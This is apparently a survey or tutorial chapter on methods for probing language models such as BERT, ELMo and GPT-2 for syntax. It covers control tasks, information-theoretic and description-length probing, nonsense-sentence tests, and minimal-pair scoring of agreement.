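A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on a linguistic task minus its accuracy on a control task, in which each word type is assigned a random tag. No language model can have learned the random tags in advance, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Even a probe that has memorised every tag in its training data has to guess the tags of words that do not occur there.

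| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise an arbitrary tag for almost any word it has seen, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

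Selectivity also casts doubt on the comparison with the untrained network. The probe with 1,000 hidden units was about equally accurate on the untrained network and on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on ELMo. Because word identities were harder to exploit in ELMo, the similar accuracy suggests that the probe relied on something ELMo had learned.

For dependency edges, the control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "the" draws the last rule, both its occurrences in "The keys near the cabinet rust" attach to "rust". The bilinear probe got 89.0% on real edges and 82.4% on random ones, a selectivity of 6.6. The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% and 93.0%, so the random rules were easier for it than English syntax. The control requires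 learning only one of three rules per word, while real edges depend on how words relate to each other, so selectivity scores from different tasks are not comparable. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher may prefer the less selective probe here, since it finds information about trees that the bilinear probe misses.

A control is useful only if it matches the shortcut that the probe might take. Belinkov notes that random labels for words suit word-level properties but do not extend easily to properties of whole sentences. Recent studies have adapted the method:

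- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests hidden states along a chain of reasoning, where position is the likely shortcut, and therefore gives all the states at one position the same random label.
- *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how models count characters, does without a control task and keeps the words in the training and test data separate.
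- Agarwal and colleagues train a control probe whose score depends on the general quality of the hidden states and not on syntax.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still presents selectivity as a standard check, but it goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that a representation encodes the property. High selectivity is evidence that the probe isn't just memorising words, but the probe could still be relying on other shortcuts.

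Control accuracy also depends on the representations being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompting-based probe that got 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other results in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Hewitt and Liang's figures support this doubt. The same linear probe predicted random tags with 75.7% accuracy from the untrained network's representations, 71.2% from ELMo's first layer and 65.2% from its second.

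### The case for the most powerful probe

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the whole search for a suitably weak probe. They defined probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T, such as a part of speech, and a hidden state R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. Nobody can calculate the second term directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. A probe's average loss on test data, its cross-entropy, estimates an upper limit on it. Writing this loss as H_q(T | R) gives

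I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

For English dependency labels, the entropy H(T) was 4.48 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT had a loss of 0.45 bits. BERT's hidden states therefore contain at least about 4.03 bits of information about the label. A weaker probe with a loss of 1 bit would have given a lower bound of 3.48 bits for the same hidden states. On this definition, the best probe is always the most accurate one, however complex it is.

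The second step uses the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information to it. This is why BERT's hidden states cannot contain more information about the parse than the sentence S does. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, it is also possible in principle to work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence. This too is processing, so it cannot add information:

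I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does. A perfect probe would get the same result from any model that gives different sentences different hidden states, so it would measure a fact about English rather than about BERT.

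The argument assumes that different sentences have different hidden states. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues considered this a mild assumption, since sentences are countable and the space of vectors is continuous. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that it holds with probability one for left-to-right transformers, such as GPT models, both at random initialisation and after training. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. But the result for untrained models strengthens the objection, because the amount of information in the hidden states cannot distinguish a trained left-to-right model from a random one.

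Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues also criticised control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best solution to the task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Selectivity therefore penalises probes that memorise well, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. These points are correct, but a control task should reward memorisation because that is what it measures.

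As an alternative, they compared BERT with fastText, a set of uncontextualised word vectors, and reported the gain in information. For dependency labels, the gain was largest in English, at 12% of H(T). For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In practice, this criterion may differ little from selectivity. According to Belinkov's review, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found the two almost equivalent.

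Some of the gains were negative, such as −0.06 bits for parts of speech in Basque. In theory this is impossible, because anyone with BERT's hidden state could work out the word and look up its fastText vector. But the probe had only 72,869 training words in Basque and could not learn to do this. So even an experiment designed to measure the amount of information partly measured how easily a probe could learn to extract it.

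### Ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make syntax easier to extract, and urged others to define "easier" precisely. This possibility is the best reply to their objection, because a probe can still show how hard the syntax is to extract.

Work on recovering text from hidden states shows that information can be fully present in them yet hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the exact input by running candidate words through the language model, one position at a time, until a hidden state matches. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that the hidden states determine a single correct answer, but that it is hard to compute efficiently. How easily information can be extracted also matters within the language model, because its later layers can do only limited computation on what earlier layers pass on.

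### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure in bits how easily labels can be extracted from hidden states. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits Alice needs to send Bob the labels. If their shared probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is one bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.07 bits when p is 0.95.

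Bob does not start with a trained probe, however. In online coding, Alice sends a first block of labels without using a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels:

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their hidden states)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

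Suppose a probe labels 16 words as singular or plural, using hidden states from either of two language models, A or B. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label and the code length of each block.

| Labels sent | Labels used in training | A: probability | A: bits | B: probability | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
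| 5–8 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 3.8 | | 9.5 |

Without a probe, encoding all 16 labels would take 16 bits. After training on all of them, the probes for A and B might be equally accurate on new words, and an ordinary probing experiment would give the models the same score. But the codelength is lower for A because its probe needed fewer examples.

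In Voita and Titov's experiments, codelength distinguished real tags from random ones more reliably than accuracy did. With ELMo's uncontextualised layer, a probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second method, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and its results agreed.

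Comparisons with an untrained network are less clear-cut because the result depends on the scale. For dependency labels, the best codelengths were 175 kilobits with uncontextualised vectors, 106 with the untrained network and 74 with trained ELMo. The untrained network accounts for about two thirds of the total reduction in codelength. Voita and Titov preferred to compare compression, the codelength without a probe divided by the codelength with one. By that measure, the untrained network accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement. It therefore helps to check which scale a paper uses before accepting its claim about how much training contributed.

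### Accuracy against complexity

Description length combines a probe's accuracy and complexity in one number. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues measure them separately. They train many probes on the same vectors, plot accuracy against complexity, and drop any probe if another is both more accurate and less complex. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier. Hewitt and Liang's results give an example if we use accuracy on random tags as a rough measure of complexity. With dropout, their probe with two hidden layers scored 97.4% on real tags and 94.1% on random ones. It is off the frontier because a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.5% and 93.4%.

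Probing has to consider both accuracy and simplicity. Pursuing accuracy alone amounts to building the best tagger, while anyone who cares only about simplicity will conclude that one-hot vectors are best. These vectors identify each word and contain nothing else, and a very simple probe can use little more than the word's identity.

Probe complexity has no agreed definition, and the choice of definition affects the result. For linear probes, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues used the rank of the probe's matrix and its nuclear norm, a measure of the matrix's size that tends to be small when the rank is low. For nonlinear probes, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise. FastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity, as measured by the nuclear norm, for part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

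They blamed the task for being too easy and switched to full dependency parsing, using a parser that can combine information across words only through the vectors it receives. In English, the area under the frontier (the Pareto hypervolume) was then 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where the treebank is tiny. These results are a good reason to probe for whole trees rather than the labels of single words or links.

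### Shortcuts in the test data

Edge probing datasets give a probe one or two stretches of text and require a label, such as the grammatical relation between two words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 of these datasets in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* and found that many test items also occur in the training data. In the Penn Treebank sets, recalling the label from training was enough to get the right answer for 97.1% of part-of-speech items, 62.2% of dependency label items, and 68.0% of items that test whether two words are linked.

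They then removed these items from the test sets. For dependency labels, the accuracy of a probe with one hidden layer fell by 7% to 86.9% with BERT, and by 32% to 44.1% with an untrained copy of BERT. Easy test items had hidden much of the difference between the two models.

Predicting links was an exception. On the filtered Penn Treebank items, the same probe got 86.7% with BERT and 80.1% with the untrained copy, while a linear probe got 64.5% and 63.1%. The linear probe probably did poorly because of its design. Its input was the average of the two words' vectors, and a linear function of an average only adds up a separate score for each word, so it cannot check whether one word fits the other. Its failure is therefore not evidence that BERT lacks the links.

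Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets. They argued that the number of bits needed to describe a simple probe then depends on how many parameters and examples there are, not on which model supplied the vectors. This argument fits linear probes better than the networks with two hidden layers that Voita and Titov used. Someone must also identify the shortcut before filtering, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra offer no automatic way to find it.

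### What to demand of a reported score

Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 but only 11 in 2023, and suggest that awareness of the method's limits may have contributed. The move to left-to-right models is another likely reason. Anyone reading a probing study, old or new, should look for the following:

- Scores for uncontextualised vectors and for an untrained copy of the model, from the same probe and test set. Without them, a UUAS of 80% is impossible to interpret.
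- A control that fits the property. For a tree probe, this could be random attachments or random trees, whereas random part-of-speech tags would not do.
- Results for several probe sizes and amounts of training data, or a codelength. If a model's advantage appears with only one size of probe, it may be due to that choice.
- A separate score for test items that a lookup table cannot solve, such as pairs of words that never occur together in the training data.
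- Results from several random seeds, especially when the paper ranks layers. In Voita and Titov's experiments, ELMo's first layer beat its second by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed and lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with another.

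## Checking that the probe reads syntax rather than meaning or word order

Graichen and colleagues examined 147 studies that used probes and found that 85% reported recovering syntax. But hidden states also reflect the meaning and position of words, and a probe can use both to guess a syntax tree. In "The dog chased the ball", a probe could correctly link "dog" to "chased" without using syntax, either because dogs often chase things or because the two words are next to each other.

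Control tasks with random labels do not expose these shortcuts, because they test whether a probe can memorise facts about single words, not whether it exploits which words go together. An untrained network is a fair check on whether the probe relies on word position, but not on whether it relies on meaning, because the network has not learned associations such as the one between "dogs" and "chase".

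Researchers can keep meaning from helping a probe by testing it on grammatical nonsense, such as Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers can tell that "ideas" is the subject of "sleep" even though the sentence makes no sense. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell pointed out that researchers who tested models' behaviour had long used such sentences, while those who trained syntactic probes mostly had not.

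### The pseudoword experiment

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell built what they called Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem. They started with one-syllable pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing, from a database subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility. Adding regular English endings by rule produced 1,361 different words. They then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of a treebank of English web text with random pseudowords of the same grammatical form. For example, "The keys near the cabinet rust" might become "The brints near the plove snarb". Words such as "the" and "near" stayed the same, as did each sentence's syntax tree.

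They trained two probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both versions of 1,398 others. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between true and predicted distances, and the perceptron probe, which only has to make the true tree the shortest one, by UUAS. The hidden states came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

Two of their baselines ignore the words. Path links each word to the next. For each sentence length, Majority counts how often each pair of positions is linked in the training sentences and builds the tree with the most frequent links, so every ten-word sentence gets the same tree. For sentences of more than 40 words there was too little training data, so Majority fell back on Path. Both baselines must score the same on pseudowords as on ordinary words.

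Every probe on the three models did worse on the pseudowords. With the perceptron probe, the models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points. They remained ahead of the baselines, in BERT's case by 20.4 points over a probe trained on context-free word vectors combined with position vectors. The structural probe's results were weaker:

- BERT's lead over Majority fell from 0.078 to 0.037, a reduction of 53%.
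- RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017, a reduction of 77%.
- GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below Path at 0.584.

Majority's score cannot change, so the reduction in BERT's lead comes entirely from the fall in BERT's correlation, which was only 0.041. The share of its lead that BERT lost is a better measure than the fall itself, because whatever correlation Majority can achieve was never evidence of syntax.

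Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also gave a reason why baselines without any words do so well. A sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻² possible trees without directions or labels, or only 125 for five words. Each of these 125 trees contains four of the ten possible links, so a tree drawn at random would get 40% of the links right on average. Some trees are also more common than others in real sentences, and a probe can learn which ones. Guessing is much harder when the probe also has to predict directions and labels.

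### What else could lower the score

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax, because the drop may come from how they trained their probes. They used only ordinary sentences, where meaning helps, so the probes may have learned to rely on meaning even if the hidden states also encode the tree in a purely syntactic form. A fairer test would also train the probes on pseudowords, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough.

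Their treatment of split words may have contributed too. Language models break unfamiliar words into pieces, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the hidden state of the first piece. The ending that marks a plural or a verb form is often in a later piece. In BERT and RoBERTa, the first piece's hidden state can include information from later pieces, but in GPT-2 it can't, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. This might partly explain why GPT-2 did worst.

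Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because syntax alone does not always determine the tree. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) gives the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon" and "I liked the twist in the plot". The parts of speech are the same, but "with a spoon" belongs to "ate" and "in the plot" belongs to "twist". If the content words are replaced with pseudowords, nothing is left to decide between the two structures, and a probe that picks the other one is marked wrong for a grammatical parse. So it is slightly too strict to expect a purely syntactic probe to do equally well on nonsense.

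The language model may also process nonsense less well. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared real grammars with artificial ones based on word position. Models did better on the real grammars, though by a smaller margin when the sentences used pseudowords. The neurons that mattered for ordinary and pseudoword sentences overlapped considerably, which suggests that models process both kinds of sentence partly in the same way.

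### Nonsense made from real words

Using real words in meaningless combinations avoids the problem of unfamiliar vocabulary. Arps and colleagues (2022) replaced words with others from similar syntactic contexts and could still recover phrase structure from all four models they tested, though their method did not guarantee grammatical sentences.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, developed a stricter method for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. They replaced a content word only with one that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, a verb with an object is replaced by another verb that can take one. Further rules corrected details such as "a" and "an". The method is not perfect, and it changed "Your cat will adjust quickly" to "Your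 health will starve inappropriateliest". In a small evaluation, native speakers rated 78% of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an older method that ignored syntactic relations.

They then trained a probe on ordinary sentences to predict directed, labelled trees, and tested it on both versions. The table gives the percentage of words the probe attached to the correct head for multilingual BERT. The last two columns, calculated from their results, give the probe's lead over the same probe trained on the model's context-free word vectors.

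| Language | Ordinary | Nonsense | Lead, ordinary | Lead, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 28.6 | 28.3 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 36.8 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The losses are much smaller than with pseudowords, and the leads over context-free vectors hardly change. In English, the probe lost 3.8 points with BERT's hidden states and 3.5 with context-free vectors. The advantage BERT gets from reading the whole sentence seems to remain when the words no longer make sense together. Multilingual GPT, a left-to-right model, lost more than BERT in every language, from 5.4 points in Russian to 12.6 in Arabic. Arps and colleagues think this is because its hidden states reflect only the preceding words.

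This test is less demanding than replacing words with pseudowords. It replaces a noun that often serves as a subject with another noun that has served as one, so words still appear in syntactic roles they have filled before. The procedure also left about 40% of English verbs unchanged because it found no suitable replacement. The two experiments used different probes and scores, so the difference between 3.8 and 15.4 does not measure the effect of unfamiliar words.

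The size of the drop depends heavily on how the nonsense sentences are made. When Arps and colleagues matched English replacement words by part of speech alone, the drop grew from 3.8 points to 8.2, so more than half of the larger drop came from the looser matching. In German it grew less, from 3.4 points to 4.7.

Acevedo and colleagues removed meaning from the hidden states of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, rather than changing the sentences. They estimated a sentence's meaning by averaging the vectors of its translations into six languages, then removed the part of the sentence's own vector that pointed in the direction of that average. This barely affected how closely the sentence's vector resembled those of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Removing a syntactic average in the same way had a stronger effect on measures of meaning. The experiment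 shows that a large current model keeps syntax and meaning partly separate, so a probe could in principle read syntax without meaning. But it used vectors for whole sentences and no parse trees, so it does not show that the usual tree probes do this.

### Word order is the bigger problem

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* suggests that probes should work better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. A word's predictability to the model had little effect on whether the probe found its links. Distance mattered far more. The drop of about 40 points with three words between subject and verb is several times the loss from nonsense in any of the five languages.

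The probes were also less accurate on links deeper in the tree. For links ten levels down, the trained probes did no better than distances between the raw hidden states. But the distance between linked words mattered more than depth when the two had opposite effects. In "The cat that the fox chases moves", the link between "fox" and "chases" is deeper than the one between "cat" and "moves", but it joins neighbouring words, and the probes recovered such inner links more accurately.

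The paper offers several explanations for why accuracy falls as links get longer. Most links in the training treebank are short, so the probe may learn to prefer neighbours. The model may encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or may represent long links incorrectly. Accuracy fell more slowly with distance for the polar probe, which also learns the direction and type of links. This suggests that at least part of the problem comes from how researchers train the probe.

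In an August 2026 study, Vigneaux and colleagues estimated the effects of distance and vocabulary with a regression that predicts how well a structural probe on BERT-base recovers each of 42 grammatical relations. Doubling the typical distance between the linked words lowers the predicted recovery rate by about 17 percentage points. At the same average distance, the probe does better on relations whose distances vary more, because they include more short links.

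The other predictor is the variety of a relation's head words. Ordinary entropy would count "car" and "automobile" as two unrelated heads, so Vigneaux and colleagues used a version that allows for similarity:

variety = −Σ p(x) log₂ [Σ Z(x, y) p(y)]

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as their head, and Z(x, y) is the similarity of two words, from 0 to 1. The outer sum runs over x and the inner one over y. For two equally common heads, the variety is 1 bit if their similarity is 0, about 0.4 bits if it is 0.5, and 0 bits if it is 1. Each additional bit of variety lowers the predicted recovery rate by about 8 points. The variety of the dependent words had no comparable effect.

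Together, these predictors account for 74% of the variation between relations. If a probe detected an abstract relation such as "object of", its accuracy should not depend on how varied the verbs are, so this is evidence from ordinary text that recovery depends partly on particular words. But it is a correlation across only 42 relations, and relations with varied heads may be harder to recover for other reasons.

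Distance affects the recovery of some relations more than others. Links to complement clauses, as in "I think he needs cookies", can be very long, but the probe recovered them almost equally well at every distance, which a preference for neighbouring words cannot explain.

To test how much the probe's results depend on word order, Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a version of RoBERTa trained on sentences with their words shuffled, which can learn which words occur together but not how they are arranged. The probe's UUAS was 9.3% on this model, compared with 81.5% on BERT-base, and the effect of distance disappeared. They concluded that the effects they had found do not come from the treebank or the scoring method.

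However, the 9.3% is suspiciously low. For a sentence of n words, a random tree gets 2/n of the links right on average, which is 9.5% for 21 words. Hewitt and Manning got 26.8% from ELMo's context-free vectors, and a probe that could identify only the words should do about as well here. Something may have gone wrong in training this probe, in which case we can learn little about word order from its failure.

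Word order in English is a strong guide to syntactic structure, so it is hard to tell whether a probe tested on English reads syntax or position. Yet Graichen and colleagues found that 69% of the articles they reviewed covered only English.

### Comparing sentences with the same tree distance

Researchers can also hold the tree distance between two words constant and change the rest of the sentence. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* did this in 13 recent left-to-right models with questions such as these:

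- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun "him" or "he" is one link from "eat" or "ate" in all three questions. The probe placed the two words farther apart in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and closest together in the "think" question. This held for all 13 models, at most of their layers. Word order could explain the greater distance in the "expect" question, where "to" comes between the two words, but not the difference between the "see" and "think" questions, because the words are adjacent in both. The same ordering appeared when the main verb stayed the same, so the verb's meaning doesn't explain it either.

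The paper attributes the pattern to phases, which are units of clause structure in Chomsky's later theory. Universal Dependencies does not mark them. More simply, "he" and the past tense "ate" may identify subject and verb more clearly than "him" and "eat" do. Comparing the sentences cannot rule this out, so the paper also intervened on the main verb's hidden state. The results fitted the theory in 8 of the 13 models. Whatever the explanation, probe distances vary by roughly 5% to 20% in these sentences while the tree distance stays the same, so a difference in probe distance need not reflect a difference in the dependency tree.

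### Running the checks

Someya and colleagues acknowledge that meaning may have influenced their results on when each part of the tree appears, and recommend testing on nonsense sentences. For an existing probe, this requires little more than a second test set:

1. Score Path and Majority on the test sentences, using the same treebank as for the probe.
2. Make a nonsense copy of the test set from real words, matching each word's syntactic context as well as its part of speech. Ask native speakers to rate a sample. If there is time, make a second copy with pseudowords, and average the pieces of split words.
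3. Test the probe on every copy, along with the same kind of probe trained on context-free vectors.
4. Train another probe on nonsense sentences and test it on both ordinary and nonsense sentences.
5. Report scores separately by relation and by distance.

Training on nonsense requires a lot of it. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an easy way to produce it by shuffling content words among positions with the same detailed part-of-speech tag, so that plural nouns replace plural nouns and past-tense verbs replace past-tense verbs. The method ignores whether a verb takes an object, so it will cause some of the extra loss that Arps and colleagues measured.

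The seriousness of a drop depends on the baselines. Suppose a probe's UUAS falls from 80% to 70% on nonsense sentences, while Path scores 49% on both. The probe's lead over Path shrinks from 31 points to 21, so about a third of the apparent evidence for syntax depended on the words making sense. If the probe on context-free vectors also loses 10 points, the loss probably comes from cues in the words themselves, and context contributes as much as before. If only the probe on the model's hidden states loses accuracy, context was helping partly through meaning.

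If a probe trained on nonsense gets back to 80% on the nonsense test set, the trees were recoverable and the original probe was relying on meaning. If it stays at 70%, the model may encode less of the tree in such sentences, or the sentences may be ambiguous. A researcher can check for ambiguity by reading some of the errors. If accuracy fell to Path's level, that probe would provide no evidence that the model encodes syntax, though the model might still encode it.

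If the score does not drop at all, the probe does not rely on meaning, but it may still rely on word position, since Path also passes this test perfectly. The score is good evidence that the probe reads syntax only if the probe also finds links between distant words that have other candidates between them.

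## Testing syntax through a model's behaviour

Behavioural tests of syntax don't use a probe. Most compare the probabilities a language model assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair. How these probabilities are calculated depends on the type of model.

### Scoring a minimal pair

A left-to-right model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the probability of a sentence is the product of these numbers. Because the products are tiny, researchers usually add logarithms instead:

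log P(sentence) = Σ log P(word t | words 1 to t − 1)

"The keys near the cabinet rust" and "The keys near the cabinet rusts" share their first five words, which add the same amount to both scores, so only the verb can make the scores differ. If the model gives "rust" a probability of 0.002 and "rusts" 0.001, it passes. It passes even if it gives "are" a far higher probability than either, because the test compares only the two forms.

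If the sentences continue after the verb, the later words also affect the scores. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.2 after "The cats" and "are" only 0.1. The next word, "numerous", has a probability of 0.001 after "is" and 0.01 after "are". The whole continuation then has a probability of 0.0002 with "is" and 0.001 with "are", so the model passes despite getting the verb wrong. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) uses this sentence to explain the problem, and reports that scoring whole sentences and scoring only the critical word gave similar results on average. But one left-to-right model, Transformer-XL, did much worse on subject–verb agreement when the whole sentence was scored. Comparing the two verb forms directly is the cleaner test of agreement.

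BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, so multiplying its predictions does not give the probability of a sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute, the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). They blank out one word at a time, record the log-probability of the missing word, and add up the results:

PLL(sentence) = Σ log P(word t | all the other words)

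With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sums for a shorter pair might look like this:

| Word blanked out | Probability in "The keys rust" | Log | Probability in "The keys rusts" | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| keys | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| rust / rusts | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.004 | −5.52 |
| PLL | | −9.21 | | −11.51 |

The grammatical sentence scores 2.3 higher. Only about 0.9 of this comes from the verb, and the other 1.4 comes from "keys", which is harder to predict when the visible verb is "rusts". PLL therefore counts agreement twice, once when the model predicts the verb and once when it predicts the noun.

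PLL scores are not on the same scale as ordinary log-probabilities. For the phrase "San Francisco", Salazar and colleagues got −8.69 from GPT-2 and −1.01 from RoBERTa. Both models gave "Francisco" a probability of nearly 40% when they could see "San". The gap comes from "San", which is unlikely as a first word, as GPT-2 scores it, but almost certain when RoBERTa can see "Francisco" after it. Researchers can therefore compare GPT-2 and BERT on how often they choose the right sentence, but not on their scores.

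Words that BERT splits into pieces cause another problem. If it splits "rusts" into "rust" and "s", each piece is easy to guess while the other is visible, and the ungrammatical sentence gets too high a score. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by also blanking out any pieces of the same word that come after the one they are scoring. The choice of version affects results even on tightly matched minimal pairs, so a paper should state which one it used.

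### The agreement studies

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences with present-tense verbs and tested LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and keep a running internal state. One LSTM was trained directly on the test task, predicting whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it, and was wrong in 0.83% of sentences. Another was trained only to predict the next word, like an ordinary language model, and chose the wrong verb form in 6.78%.

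Both error rates should be compared with a baseline. A network that received only the common nouns before the verb, in order, had an error rate of 4.2%, so in about 95% of these sentences the nouns are enough to predict the verb's number without a syntax tree. The sentences with attractors are more informative. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the LSTM trained on the task had an error rate of about 6%, compared with 46% for the nouns-only network. The next-word LSTM did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. Even a much larger language model from Google, among the best of its time, had an error rate of 28.5% with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is not enough to learn agreement.

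Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) cast doubt on that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. Their LSTMs, tuned more carefully and trained only on next-word prediction, came close to the specially trained network's accuracy on the 2016 sentences.

Their main experiment removed cues from meaning. They took sentences from treebanks in four languages, with at least three words between the two words that agree, and made nine nonsense versions of each. To do this, they replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The table shows how often the models chose the right form, in percent. The baseline model relies on counts of sequences of up to five words.

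| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Baseline, original | Baseline, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

Italian speakers who took the same test scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones. They lost 6.1 points, almost as many as the LSTM's 6.6. A drop on nonsense sentences is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on meaning, unless people do clearly better on the same sentences.

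The English result is less solid than the others. It covers 41 sentences and two constructions, and the average drop of 7 points combines opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when a clause separated subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% when the sentence joined two verbs, as in the example about marriage equality. Gulordava and colleagues explain the rise by ambiguous originals such as "if you have any questions or need", where the noun "needs" would also be acceptable. Random replacement tended to remove such ambiguities. The evidence that the model handles English subject-verb agreement without help from meaning is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

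*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) adapted these tests to BERT by blanking out the verb and comparing the scores BERT gave its singular and plural forms. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT-base chose the right form 96% or 97% of the time, whether there was one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, it scored 83% and the LSTM 74%. Goldberg also used template sentences from a 2018 study by Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen. On those with a prepositional phrase after the subject, such as "The keys near the cabinet rust", BERT and people both scored 85%, and an LSTM scored 57%.

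BERT had an advantage over the LSTMs because it could use the words after the verb and was trained on more text, including Wikipedia, the source of the 2016 sentences. Goldberg removed sentences with "is" or "are" from the Wikipedia and nonsense sets, because a noun after the verb can show whether the verb should be singular or plural, as in "The keys are heirlooms". Goldberg also dropped pairs unless both verb forms were single items in BERT's vocabulary, and warned that the results are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The scores of 83% and 85% are better evidence of syntax than the 97%, because the nonsense sentences cannot have been in BERT's training data and the templates were designed to exclude easy cues.

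### BLiMP

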